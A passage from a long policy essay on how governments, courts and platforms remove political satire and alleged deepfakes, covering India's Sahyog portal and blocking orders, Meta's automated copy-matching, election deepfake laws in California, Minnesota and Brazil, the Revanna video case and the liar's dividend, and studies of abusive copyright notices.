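The Supreme Court of India upheld section 69A in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* in 2015, partly because its grounds were narrow and it came with these safeguards. Under section 79(3)(b), the safe-harbour provision, a platform loses protection if it ignores a government notice about unlawful content, and officials treat this as a power to demand removal. The three-hour deadline is in the rule that implements section 79(3)(b), not in the separate procedure for section 69A.

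In 2024 the government launched Sahyog, an online portal through which agencies send section 79(3)(b) notices to platforms. The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Government figures in Sinha's *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (2026) show that state authorities, not the central government, sent 82 percent of the links that platforms received between March and July 2026.

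X challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court, arguing that section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its immunity, and that officials who want something blocked must use section 69A and its safeguards. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the challenge in September 2025. He regarded the portal as a legitimate way to enforce the law online, and held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to Indian citizens.

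The second reason makes challenges by Indians especially important. DigiPub, an association of Indian digital news publishers, appealed against the ruling, as X did, and the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani sued separately in Bombay. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted all four cases while it considered the government's request that it take them over, as Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reported. The stay left the portal running. The Bombay judges then adjourned Kamra's and Jagtiani's petitions indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

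The portal also has an obvious legitimate use, since a single channel for police notices helps against fraud and abuse. In October 2026 the Supreme Court said that Sahyog could help detect and remove child abuse material and that it hoped the government would expand what the portal can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). In a deepfake case, the Gujarat High Court had told X to join the portal, and in August the company asked the judges to change that direction, LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reported. X objects that the portal gives officials a way around the safeguards for political speech.

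### Satire of Modi, February to April 2026

In early 2026, platforms blocked users in India from seeing many posts that mocked Modi. The table lists the legal power cited for blocking the best-documented ones.

| What disappeared | When | Legal power cited |
|---|---|---|
| The Wire's Instagram account, after an animated satire | 9 February, for over two hours | Unclear |
| AI-made satire by the opposition Congress party | February to March | Unclear |
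| Two cartoons by Satish Acharya on X | March | Section 69A |
| A post by *The Caravan* with a 2002 magazine cover | March | Section 69A |
| Twelve X accounts, including "Dr Nimo Yadav" | About 19 March | Section 69A |
| Material by the comedian Pulkit Mani | By 11 April | "Legal requests", with no section named |

The clearest of these removals rest on a blocking power that is much older than the new deepfake rules and has its own procedure. None of the published notices appears to rely on the definition of synthetic media, and Meta blocked the account of The Wire, an Indian news site, the day before the ministry announced the amendments.

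Acharya's cartoons were about India's response to the American and Israeli war on Iran. One showed a blindfolded Modi beside a body labelled "Killed by USA & Israel", according to DW. X told him that the IT ministry had cited section 69A and that the law prevented the company from saying more, South First reported. Acharya said X had been sending him notices about government demands for years without removing the cartoons, but in March it complied. In a post quoted by The Siasat Daily's *Govt orders mass takedown of social media posts criticising, mocking PM Modi*, he said a cartoon usually reaches ten times more readers once a politician tries to stop it. Someone with two hundred followers can't count on that, though it may be true for a famous cartoonist.

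Mani's case is less clear. He had imitated Modi's laughter and awkward hugs with foreign leaders, and Khandekar reports that platforms withheld his material at the request of Indian authorities. A comedian's impersonation is not necessarily a deepfake. Without the order, it is impossible to say which power officials used or what they thought was unlawful.

The *Caravan* post, which contained no satire, promoted a 2022 article with a picture of an April 2002 *India Today* cover that called Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat, a "Hero of Hatred". *The Caravan*'s editor said that X had received a section 69A order, according to Millat Times' *Several X accounts critical of Modi govt withheld in India*. X also withheld the account of the journalist and activist Sandeep Singh, whose profile mentioned only a legal request.

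The Congress party's posts are the closest match to the ministry's new definition. Supriya Shrinate, a party spokeswoman, said that platforms had removed nine satirical posts made with AI. But it is unclear from her complaint how realistic the posts looked or on what grounds they were removed.

The government also targeted critics outside the opposition. X withheld the accounts of two far-right activists who had criticised new regulations for universities. This counts against the theory that officials simply protect Modi's supporters, but it fits the theory that they remove criticism of the government from any political side.

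### What the ministry gave as its reasons

The "Dr Nimo Yadav" case offers a rare view of the government's reasoning because Prateek Sharma, who ran the parody account, sued, and X gave the confidential order to the court. The ministry wrote on 18 March that he had used photographs, videos and "AI-manipulated content" to question the government and defame Modi, according to Moneylife's *Delhi High Court Orders Dr Nimo Yadav X Account To Be Restored*. It added that such false information might affect public order and threaten internal security.

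Defamation is not one of section 69A's grounds, so the ministry needed its argument about public order. As reported, that argument is weak, because Indian courts require a close connection between speech and disorder, and almost any false statement about a prime minister might anger someone. In court, the government's lawyer complained that the posts portrayed Modi in "bad taste", which is not a ground either. Khandekar's example of Sharma's work, "Elect a clown, expect a circus", is an opinion and involves no AI manipulation.

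Some of Sharma's other posts may have been worse. If he had published a realistic fake video of Modi announcing a war, the government would have had a serious case for removing it quickly. But one such video wouldn't justify blocking an entire account. South First reported that X told the ministry that blocking entire accounts was disproportionate.

In early April, Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav, who had granted the woman's injunction against explicit images in July 2025, let X restore the account. He kept the posts cited in the order offline until a government committee could review them, according to PTI (2026). Sharma called this a victory. ThePrint's *HC order to restore ‘Dr Nimo Yadav’ X account* (2026) reported that ministry officials called it a validation of their process. Sharma could publish again, but the ministry kept the disputed jokes offline without having to show that they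 were unlawful.

Kaurav's order didn't settle matters for every account. In September, Kumar Nayan, the satirist behind "Nehr Who", was again challenging the blocking of his X account (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Stand On 'Nehr Who' Plea*). *Molitics*, a digital news platform, also went to the Delhi High Court after Facebook made its page unavailable across India on 29 March (Unnikrishnan, 2026, *Can State Take Down Your Post Without Hearing?*).

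The government defends its takedowns by saying that most of them over the past two years have targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in), an Indian digital-rights group, found that most of the content removed after a large youth protest in 2026 was political. *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) reports both claims. Both could be true, because the government is describing all removals, while SFLC.in looked at those that followed one protest. Scammers rarely complain to digital-rights groups, so any collection of user complaints will overrepresent political content. The government could settle much of the argument by publishing its orders with victims' names removed.

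In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court ruled that authorities must give the uploader a copy of any takedown notice they send to the platform, according to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*. The case concerned a police notice against the Facebook page of Haryana 24 News Network. Mehta reports in *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders* that the judge set the notice aside because the officer lacked the authority to send it, and ordered Meta to restore the page within 24 hours. Meta could have spotted the officer's lack of authority from the notice, but under a three-hour deadline it had little reason to look.

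### Automatic removal of copies

The February amendments made one change that clearly affects political speech. Large platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use automated tools, but they must now use technical measures to find and remove material "exactly identical" to anything they have already removed under a section 79(3)(b) notice. They must also provide "appropriate human oversight" and review the tools for accuracy and bias, according to Vengattil and Kalra (2026), in *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*.

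The Madras High Court wanted copy-matching for the woman lawyer whose private videos kept resurfacing. But people reuse photographs of politicians in unrelated posts. Suppose a scammer puts a genuine portrait of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, into a fake advertisement, and the police order Meta to remove the advertisement. If the software matches the portrait rather than the whole advertisement, it will also remove a birthday greeting that uses the same portrait.

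Something like this may have happened in India. Meta restricted more than a hundred times as many items there in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and attributed the rise to detecting "100% identical copies", not to more government requests. On 25 November a national secretary of the Indian Youth Congress, the party's youth wing, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the copying rule. He listed posts that Meta had made unavailable, including a birthday greeting between party workers, a wedding invitation and a tribute to Gandhi's father. He argued that the posts had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common. In its notices, Meta referred to an automated system that it ran because of legal requirements, but it did not identify an order in any of them.

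Photo matching could explain some of these removals without any political bias at Meta, but not the removal of a post that contained only Gandhi's name. Meta told the party that it is neutral, that it was following Indian law, and that it was still refining its system. The company opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027. The outcome matters to others besides Congress. Sinha reports that Instagram's automated system restricted Acharya's account from September to October, and that the legal news site LiveLaw brought its own challenge after Instagram removed its videos about Supreme Court proceedings.

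The Cockroach Janata Party, a satirical movement named after a remark by India's chief justice about unemployed young people, had more Instagram followers than any established Indian party. Its account became temporarily unavailable after a protest on 20 July, according to Iyer (2026) in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*. The founder blamed Modi personally, but the timing doesn't show who ordered the removal.

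### Misused photographs of judges playing badminton

Requests for removal sometimes come from outside the government. In June 2026 India's national badminton association asked the Delhi High Court to make the government remove reports about a tournament in London for judges and lawyers. Some of the material was false. People had circulated pictures of the chief justice playing badminton in Delhi in 2025 as if they had been taken in London, and claimed that 75 judges and the law minister had flown over for the event.

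On 19 June, without hearing from the publishers, Justice Tejas Karia directed the government to have the listed material removed, along with anything "substantially similar". According to an analysis in *The Wire*, some of the listed news reports had described the rumours as false. The *National Herald* reported that 75 judges had not travelled and that the minister had not attended. It also reported that two high court judges had played, and asked who had sponsored the event and whether judges should take part in private tournaments.

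Those are ordinary questions about powerful people. Karia called the material plainly false and malicious without examining each article. He also ordered platforms to hand over the uploaders' names, bank details and connection records. The pictures were real photographs with false descriptions, so better deepfake detection would not have helped. The journalists' reports were removed partly because they had repeated a false story to correct it.

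### Labelled and edited videos of leaders

On 17 September 2025, before an election in the Indian state of Bihar, the Patna High Court ordered the removal of an AI-generated video from social media until it could consider the case further. The court was acting on a public interest petition. The state branch of Congress had posted the video, which was labelled as AI-generated. In it, Modi's mother, who died in 2022, appears to him in a dream and scolds him for exploiting her for votes. The BJP called the video an insult to a dead woman, and Congress replied that it showed only a mother correcting her son.

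The objection to using a dead relative is stronger than a politician's usual complaint, because Modi's mother never held office and could not reply. But the video made an argument about how Modi campaigns, its makers did not hide that they had invented the scene, and few viewers can have mistaken the dream it showed for real footage. If the problem was disrespect, a label would not have fixed it. As in a private suit, an interim order could also keep the video offline until after the vote.

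South Korea's regulator did not need AI as a reason to have a video of the country's president blocked. In 2023 someone recut a 2022 campaign speech by Yoon Suk Yeol so that he seemed to confess to ruling badly. The 46-second clip was made with ordinary editing. Its original title called the confession imaginary, but people reposted it without that title. In February 2024, less than two months before a general election, the police asked the Korea Communications Standards Commission to act, and it told platforms to block the clip as material likely to cause serious social disorder.

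South Korea had just banned AI deepfakes in election campaigning for the ninety days before a vote, but the commission used its general power over online content rather than that ban. Its concern about the untitled copies was reasonable, since a viewer who saw only ten seconds of one might have been confused. But a president confessing on television that he had ruined the country is a fairly clear joke, and a notice on the clip would have dealt with the confusion.

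In India and South Korea, officials who wanted satire removed could rely on broad older powers. Repealing a deepfake law would have left those powers in place. A narrow definition of deepfakes protects satirists only if the government can't order their work removed on other legal grounds.

### California's laws and the Harris parody

The First Amendment makes it hard for American officials to order a platform to remove a political joke, but some states have tried to regulate election deepfakes. The leading case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began with a parody campaign advertisement made in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, a conservative satirist who publishes as "Mr Reagan". In it, a synthetic copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without that label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that manipulating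 a voice in such an advertisement should be illegal.

AB 2839, one of two relevant laws Newsom signed on 17 September, applied to people who distributed deceptive content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment. It covered content about candidates if it was distributed in the 120 days before an election and was likely to damage their reputation or electoral prospects. Distributors were liable only if they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Candidates and people who received the content could sue. Satirists were exempt only if they added a disclosure, which in a video had to be as large as the largest other text on the screen.

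The other law, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. It required them to remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report and to label other content. It exempted parody and satire, but platforms would have had to decide which posts qualified.

Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the laws. On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, blocked almost all of AB 2839. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks to elections, but wrote that the law acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He reasoned that it covered falsehoods that caused no legally recognised harm, that older laws on defamation, privacy and copyright already offered remedies, and that critics could answer most deceptive content with their own speech. The disclosure requirement failed too, because text of the required size would have filled the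 screen of Kohls's video.

The point about the label is convincing, because a disclosure that fits in a corner is a modest burden but one that covers the picture is effectively a ban. The argument for answering speech with speech is weaker when a fake is released the evening before an election, because the candidate has no time to reply. The argument also depends on the reply reaching the people who saw the fake.

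X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site *The Babylon Bee* joined the litigation. In August 2025 Mendez ruled against both laws. He held that AB 2655 conflicted with section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, so he did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment. He struck down AB 2839 as unconstitutional. States can't override section 230, but Congress can, and it imposed removal duties in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A federal law requiring the removal of election deepfakes would still have to survive the First Amendment argument that Mendez left undecided for AB 2655.

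### Minnesota's criminal law

In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to distribute certain deepfakes before an election. The law covers deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent and shared with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. The sharer must know that the item is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is one. The law has no explicit exemption for parody, but it applies only if a reasonable person would believe that the depicted speech or conduct really happened.

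Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared his Harris video, challenged the law in September 2024. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it while the case continued. She reasoned that Kohls faced no real threat of prosecution, because he labelled his videos as parody and said that no reasonable person would believe them. She also found that Franson had waited too long after the law passed to claim that she needed urgent relief. Provinzino did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

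Her reading protects Kohls from prosecution but makes it harder for him to challenge the law. It is less reassuring for people who repost his work without the label, though a prosecutor would have to prove what they knew and intended. That requirement protects careless sharers much better than a takedown deadline does, because platforms remove posts without a trial to examine anyone's intentions.

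X filed its own case against the Minnesota law in April 2025. It argued that the threat of criminal penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful political speech, and that section 230 overrides the statute. Unlike Kohls, X can't say that all the material it carries is labeled as parody, so its case is a better test of how the law affects doubtful posts.

### Brazil's ban without a parody test

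Brazil's electoral court adopted a much broader rule in 2024. It bans synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person gave permission. Candidates who break the rule can lose their registration or, if elected, their office.

The ban clearly covers a fake confession designed to deceive voters. Its wording could also cover material like the Congress video of Modi's mother or Kohls's advertisement if a Brazilian campaign used it, because the ban applies to synthetic material even when it is labelled or obviously a joke. Judges can still weigh the constitutional protection of humour, and Brazil's Supreme Court struck down restrictions on election satire in 2018. How electoral judges treated AI satire in the October 2026 election therefore can't be determined from the rule's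 wording alone. It depends on whether they asked if voters were likely to believe the satire, or only whether a campaign had made it with AI.

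## Authentic recordings and reports dismissed as fake

Nobody disputed that the Harris advertisement and the video of Modi's mother were fabricated. Falsely calling a genuine recording a deepfake can do more damage, because the recording may be the best evidence of a crime. In the best-documented example, a member of parliament from the Indian state of Karnataka went to court over "morphed" videos of himself. Two years later, a judge convicted him of raping a woman who appears in four of the leaked videos.

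### Prajwal Revanna's injunction

Prajwal Revanna, a grandson of the former prime minister H. D. Deve Gowda, represented the constituency of Hassan from 2019 to 2024. In 2023 he sued 86 media houses and three individuals in a Bengaluru civil court. The court granted an injunction on 2 June, citing a "threat of broadcasting or circulating fake news and morphed videos" about him, according to Oneindia's *Obscene Video Case*, which relayed an *Indian Express* report. Revanna later admitted at his rape trial that he had sued and obtained a stay.

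The injunction stopped publication in advance, so there was no post for a platform to take down. Its literal wording covered only fakes. Journalists told BOOM that there are ways around an order against defamatory reporting and that the media should consider taking the risk. But an editor who published the videos would have had to rely on a judge later accepting them as genuine.

A different Bengaluru judge was more careful in May 2024, when Deve Gowda and his son H. D. Kumaraswamy asked for protection from false reports linking them to the scandal. He barred false and doctored items about the two men, but said outlets could still publish if they had substantial evidence and relied on truth as their defence, Bar and Bench reported.

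Revanna's lawsuit may have helped the videos get out. His former driver, Karthik, testified that he had copied them from Revanna's phone. Revanna made him defendant number 88 in the suit, and Karthik gave a pen drive of the material to a lawyer, Devaraje Gowda, to prepare his defence. Karthik says Gowda, a BJP politician who had lost an election to Revanna's father, refused to return the pen drive. Karthik told South First that he gave copies to nobody else, but Gowda claims that Karthik also passed the videos to Congress party leaders.

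The injunction was only one reason the public heard so little for almost eleven months. Gowda mentioned the "obscene pictures" and the gag order at a press briefing in January 2024, but said he was holding the videos back out of respect for the women in them. He also warned the BJP's state president in a letter that the videos could be used against the party if it backed a candidate from Revanna's party in Hassan. The alliance chose Revanna anyway. In April 2024, days before Hassan voted, people began passing the videos around on pen drives. Revanna left for Germany after the vote, and the police arrested him when he returned on 31 May.

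### What the forensic tests found

On 1 August 2025 a judge in Bengaluru convicted Revanna of repeatedly raping a domestic worker and recording the assaults. Deccan Herald reported that the judge sentenced him to life imprisonment the next day, in the first of four rape cases. The judgment, Bangalore District Court's *Sit, Cid, Bengaluru vs Prajwal Revanna* (2025), describes the tests in detail.

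The police never found the phone that recorded the videos. They had copies from Karthik's Samsung phone, including four videos in which the woman identified herself. One examiner found the files in the phone's download folder, with creation dates but nothing to identify the device that filmed them. Another compared the frames and concluded that nobody had edited or morphed the videos. He found a jump at 31 seconds in one of them, but judged the frames continuous.

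Even an unedited video could show someone other than the accused. Kava (2024), in *The evidence trail in the Prajwal Revanna sexual assault case*, reported that Revanna's face was not visible in any of around 2,000 clips. Investigators therefore had to compare other parts of his body with the footage. According to Newslaundry's *How the SIT proved Prajwal Revanna’s guilt* (2025), he refused to let doctors photograph his body, so investigators sought a court's approval, and experts then matched ten marks on his hands and genitals to the footage. Examiners also matched his voice and found his DNA on the woman's clothes.

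By the time of the trial, Revanna's argument had changed. His lawyers attacked how the police had handled the phone and its copies, but when they cross-examined the woman, they suggested that the man in the videos was somebody else, not that the videos were fake. The judge treated the 2023 lawsuit as supporting evidence that the videos existed. The lawsuit is weak evidence by itself, since an innocent man might also sue over fakes he had heard about. The evidence from body marks, voice and DNA is much stronger.

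These findings concern four videos of one woman, not everything on the pen drives. The link to the injunction depends partly on Karthik's testimony that the videos in the media were the ones he had given his lawyer for the suit. If he is right, the case is also unusually good evidence of bad faith, because the judge found that Revanna had filmed the assaults himself and so must have known the videos were real.

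The evidence is still disputed in at least one case. On 31 July 2026, the Karnataka High Court told a trial court to consider Revanna's objections to a pen drive in a rape case (Prasad, 2026, *Karnataka High Court Directs Trial Court To Consider Prajwal Revanna's Objections*). He was still in prison that September (James, 2026, *Prajwal Revanna Sent To 2-Day Police Custody Over Recovery Of Mobile Phone*).

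The women had their own reasons for wanting the videos offline. The domestic worker's son-in-law testified that he learned of the rape when someone told him about a video and he opened it. To protect the women, a court could have banned everyone from sharing the images while leaving journalists free to describe what they showed and who had filmed them. Revanna's claim that the videos were fake protected him instead, because it made a report about the videos look as unlawful as the videos themselves.

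### Orders against videos nobody had published

Other politicians in Karnataka had already used the possibility of fakes to restrain the media. In March 2021 a state minister, Ramesh Jarkiholi, resigned over a video that allegedly showed him seeking sexual favours in return for a government job. He denied the allegations. Journalists hinted that 19 similar videos existed, and six of his fellow ministers went to court before anyone published one. The court barred 68 media houses from carrying defamatory material about the six, according to The Swaddle.

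In their petition, the ministers mentioned deepfakes of Barack Obama and Queen Elizabeth and argued that viewers would believe similar videos of Indian politicians, ThePrint reported. They also complained of coverage "creating sarcastic views on them", which has nothing to do with deepfakes. They did not have to show that any particular video was fake, because they were asking for protection from videos that might not exist. There is no public evidence that the order suppressed a genuine video.

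In April 2023, BJP legislator Sanjeeva Matandoor won an injunction against the publication of allegedly morphed pictures of him while he waited for his party to name its election candidates (Plumber, 2023, *Bengaluru Court Restrains Media From Publishing BJP MLA Sanjeeva Matandoor's "Morphed" Pictures*). He may have been the victim of a real smear, but the court granted the injunction before hearing from the media, and no forensic finding about the pictures appears to be public.

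A year later, during the uproar over Revanna, the son of another BJP politician obtained an order against 50 outlets. According to The News Minute's *One more gag order*, it covered "any alleged explicit visuals" of him described in his complaint. That wording would cover real visuals as well as fake ones.

Many such gag orders do not involve synthetic media. The Federal found that eighteen Karnataka legislators obtained gag orders in 2023, many before any story had appeared. One legislator and his son, who faced corruption charges, then had 46 media houses restrained. Courts already grant these injunctions readily, and claiming that a video is morphed gives politicians another argument for obtaining them.

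### Denials without a removal request

Most politicians who call a recording fake seem to take no further action. In April 2023, the BJP's leader in the state of Tamil Nadu released two audio clips that he attributed to Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister. In the first, the speaker accused members of the chief minister's family of accumulating 300 billion rupees. In the second, the speaker criticised his own party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan said that the clips were fabricated and that people can now easily fake a voice.

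*Rest of World*, a technology news site, had independent experts examine both clips and published the results in July. The experts judged the second clip authentic but did not reach a clear conclusion about the first, whose sound quality was poor. Their findings are good evidence against Thiagarajan's denial of the second clip, though not proof. They are not evidence that the accusation in the first clip was true, since a genuine recording can contain a false rumour.

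Thiagarajan does not appear to have sued or asked a platform to remove the clips, so the case is an example of a disputed denial rather than misuse of a takedown system. The denial may not have helped him much. The chief minister moved him from finance to the less powerful IT ministry in May, though possibly for other reasons.

Donald Trump gave a more casual example in September 2025. A reporter asked him about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, and he said it was probably made with AI. His staff had already told journalists that the video showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump then described the tactic clearly, saying that if something really bad happened, he might have to "just blame AI". He was probably joking, he may not have known what his staff had said, and he did not ask anyone to remove the video.

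### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the "liar's dividend" in their 2019 article *Deep Fakes*. As more people learn that software can fabricate convincing video and audio, a liar can more plausibly dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Teaching the public about deepfakes therefore increases the dividend. The liar only has to make enough people unsure whether the recording is real.

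Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about real political scandals and then read hypothetical responses from the politicians involved. Some responses stressed that widespread misinformation makes it hard to know what is true. Others blamed the story on political opponents and tried to rally supporters. The researchers compared support for the politicians among people who had seen different responses or none.

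Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among respondents who had only read about the scandal, whether they supported or opposed the politician's party. The claims worked better than silence or an apology. They made little difference when respondents had seen the scandal on video. They did not reduce general trust in the media, so the benefit seems to come from doubt about the particular story.

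The difference between text and video matters for takedowns. Suppose a journalist posts the video of the minister accepting an envelope of cash, and the minister calls it a deepfake. While people can watch the video, his denial probably won't help him much. If a platform removes it, most people will only read descriptions of it, and a false denial worked in the experiments when people read a description instead of watching a video. This suggests that a liar could gain much more from combining a denial with a removal request than from either alone. That is an inference, because nobody in the experiments had a video taken away from them.

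There are reasons to be cautious about the result for video. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, and viewers who have since seen many good fakes may be more willing to believe a politician's denial. The researchers also did not test audio, which is easier to fake than video and gives listeners less to check. Finally, participants answered a survey about a hypothetical statement, whereas people following a real scandal for weeks would see journalists and opponents challenge the denial.

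### Testing a recording before the deadline

A platform that receives a claim like Revanna's cannot investigate it as his prosecutors did. The police seized Karthik's phone on 30 April 2024, and the forensic laboratory received it for this case on 20 August, 112 days later. For part of that time the laboratory was examining the phone for a related case. American platforms have 48 hours to act on a notice about intimate images, and platforms in India have three hours to obey a government order.

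Detection software can score a recording within minutes, and a person can search for an earlier copy of the footage within an hour. But the strongest evidence against Revanna came from photographs of his body and samples of his voice, which the police could collect only because he was in custody. An uploader might be able to supply the original file or name a witness, but platforms often remove a post before asking.

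Detection software is also less reliable on the material that people share. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected fakes and genuine items that had circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored 50 percent lower on the video than on older benchmarks, and 48 percent lower on the audio. Commercial tools did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both fakes and detectors have changed since then, so these figures don't measure today's tools, but they do show that a good score on older fakes is a poor guide to how well a detector will handle newer ones.

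Even a very good detector would leave a platform in doubt. Suppose public figures report 1,000 videos as deepfakes, and 900 of them really are. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds would give these results:

| | Detector finds it fake | Detector finds it genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 900 actual fakes | 855 | 45 |
| 100 genuine videos | 5 | 95 |

When the detector labeled a video fake, it would be right more than 99 percent of the time. But of the 140 videos it passed as genuine, 45 would be fakes, or almost one in three. A platform that loses more by leaving up a fake than by removing a genuine video may therefore remove all 140, including the 95 genuine videos that the detector identified correctly.

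A short clip that has been compressed, cropped and forwarded through a messaging app is harder still to assess, as is a genuine video in which someone has replaced a few words. A claimant's lawyer could have cited the jump at 31 seconds in one of the Revanna videos as a sign of editing, and an examiner would have needed time to explain why it wasn't. It is unclear how well the examiner's laboratory could detect deepfakes. According to the judgment, he admitted that it "can detect partial software, deep fake", which could mean several things. Deccan Herald reported that forensic laboratories in Karnataka were struggling to keep up with demand in late 2025.

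This need not delay the removal of sexual images, since a woman shown in a video like Revanna's deserves to have it taken down quickly whether or not it is genuine. But three hours is rarely enough to find out whether a bribery video is fake.

### Whistleblowers

There is very little direct evidence about whistleblowers. Public reporting appears to contain no confirmed case of a platform taking down an insider's genuine recording because a powerful person reported it as a deepfake. The closest case is that of Karthik, Revanna's driver, though it is an awkward example.

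On 23 April 2024, the police registered a case against Karthik and four others for leaking the videos, according to The Week's *Prajwal Revanna sex video case* (2024). They registered the first case against Revanna and his father five days later. Two courts denied Karthik anticipatory bail, and the police arrested him that June. They had already arrested Devaraje Gowda, the lawyer, on the same accusation, as Deccan Herald reported. Karthik later testified for the prosecution at Revanna's trial, and in early 2026 he was one of 39 people named in a charge sheet over the leak, according to South First's *Prajwal Revanna case* (2026). The group allegedly bought 70 pen drives to spread the material.

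According to Deccan Herald, investigators allege that Karthik memorised Revanna's PIN, copied the videos when he was alone with the phone, and later hid this by falsely reporting his own phones lost. At the rape trial, prosecutors had included the loss of one of those phones in their account of how the videos reached the police. Revanna's lawyers may well use the contradiction in his other cases, though it doesn't explain away the marks on his body.

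Karthik's motives are also in dispute. Investigators say he wanted revenge after falling out with Revanna over land, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Prajwal Revanna Case*. Karthik testified that Revanna and others had forced him to sign over 13.5 acres and that the police closed his complaint for lack of evidence. He says he gave the videos to Gowda to get justice for his family. He could have wanted both revenge and justice, and neither motive affects whether the videos were real.

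The prosecution over the leak is not clearly retaliation. Whoever handed out the pen drives exposed dozens of women to their neighbours, and some of the women might have preferred a quiet complaint to the police. But the man who copied Revanna's videos is now a defendant, which may discourage an employee who finds a similar video on a politician's phone from exposing it.

Cases like this could easily stay hidden. An injunction granted before publication leaves researchers no deleted post to find. Anonymous uploaders cannot protest about a removal without attracting attention, and Indian judges often order platforms to identify who posted the disputed material. Some newspapers face so many of these suits that another is hardly worth reporting. *The Hindu*, which is based in Chennai, faced more than 80 injunction suits in Bengaluru in 2023 and none in Chennai, according to The News Minute's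 *Threat to free speech*. A lawyer told the outlet that some colleagues keep a list of 30 to 50 media houses and sue all of them, whether or not they have covered the story.

Such cases may also be rare. An insider with a recording may go to a journalist or the police instead of posting it, and a politician who had a genuine video removed would risk drawing attention to it. Many insiders leak documents, which rules on synthetic audio and video mostly don't cover. But calling a document fake can still help a claimant in court, as it probably helped the Isha Foundation against Shyam Meera Singh.

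## Measured abuse of copyright notices

In 2002 Google began sending the copyright notices it received to a public archive now called Lumen, and researchers have studied the improper ones ever since. Nobody keeps a list of the whistleblowers' recordings that platforms remove, so the researchers' counts are the best available guide to how people use a fast removal system open to everyone. However, most of the notices have nothing to do with powerful people.

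### What a random sample contained

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) set the standard baseline in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They took all 288,675 unredacted notices in the archive from May to October 2013. One notice can list hundreds of links, so they counted each removal request separately, for a total of 108 million. A team that included Berkeley law students checked a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, comparing the work the sender was protecting with the material the sender wanted removed.

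In 4.2 percent of the requests, the reported material did not match the copyrighted work at all. A British music trade association reported a film called *The House of Usher* to protect songs by the singer Usher. An agent for the television company HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* to protect the series *Girls*. The same agent reported page 280 of the search results for "real estate agent" to protect the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*. If the sample is representative, senders made about 4.5 million such requests in six months.

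A much larger share, 28.4 percent, raised at least one question about validity. Most often, in 15.4 percent of requests, the notice may not have met the law's basic requirements, usually because it did not clearly identify the original work or the alleged copy. Another 7.3 percent targeted something that might have been fair use, such as a remix. These figures are probably too low. In about a quarter of cases, the reviewers could not examine the reported material, often because it was already offline, and they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

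A blog post hosted by the University of Akron objected that the study covered only one search engine and a tiny fraction of the 108 million requests. The first objection is fair, since 99.8 percent of the requests concerned Google's web search and the archive had no notices about YouTube. The second is mistaken, because the precision of a random sample depends on the sample's size and barely on the population's. A sample of 1,826 gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points.

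The bigger problem is that the sample is mostly about piracy. More than two-thirds of the requests targeted torrent and file-search sites, while only 0.1 percent, or one or two requests, targeted news sites. If 10,000 of the 108 million requests had been attempts to suppress journalism, there would have been an 84 percent chance that the sample contained none of them. The study is therefore good evidence of how often automated senders make mistakes, but it can't show how often people use copyright against critics.

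### Bad notices from honest senders

Questionable notices are often just careless, as when a sender confuses *The House of Usher* with the singer Usher. Some bad requests remove nothing. In November 2026, the company that owns Pornhub was Google's most prolific sender of takedown requests, but most of the links it reported were not in Google's search index, according to Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*.

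Careless notices can still harm journalism. In 2024 Lumen described a flood of wrongful copyright requests, many targeting local news pages, according to a list of Lumen's work published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. If Google complied, the result was over-removal, but the requests were misuse only if the senders were trying to hide the news.

Removal can also make a mistake harder to correct. *A First-Hand Look at the Messy Underbelly of DMCA 512(c) Takedowns*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts a removal from the document-sharing site Scribd. Ten days later, the agent who had sent the notice wrote that she might have included one link by mistake. But she couldn't check, because Scribd had taken the document down.

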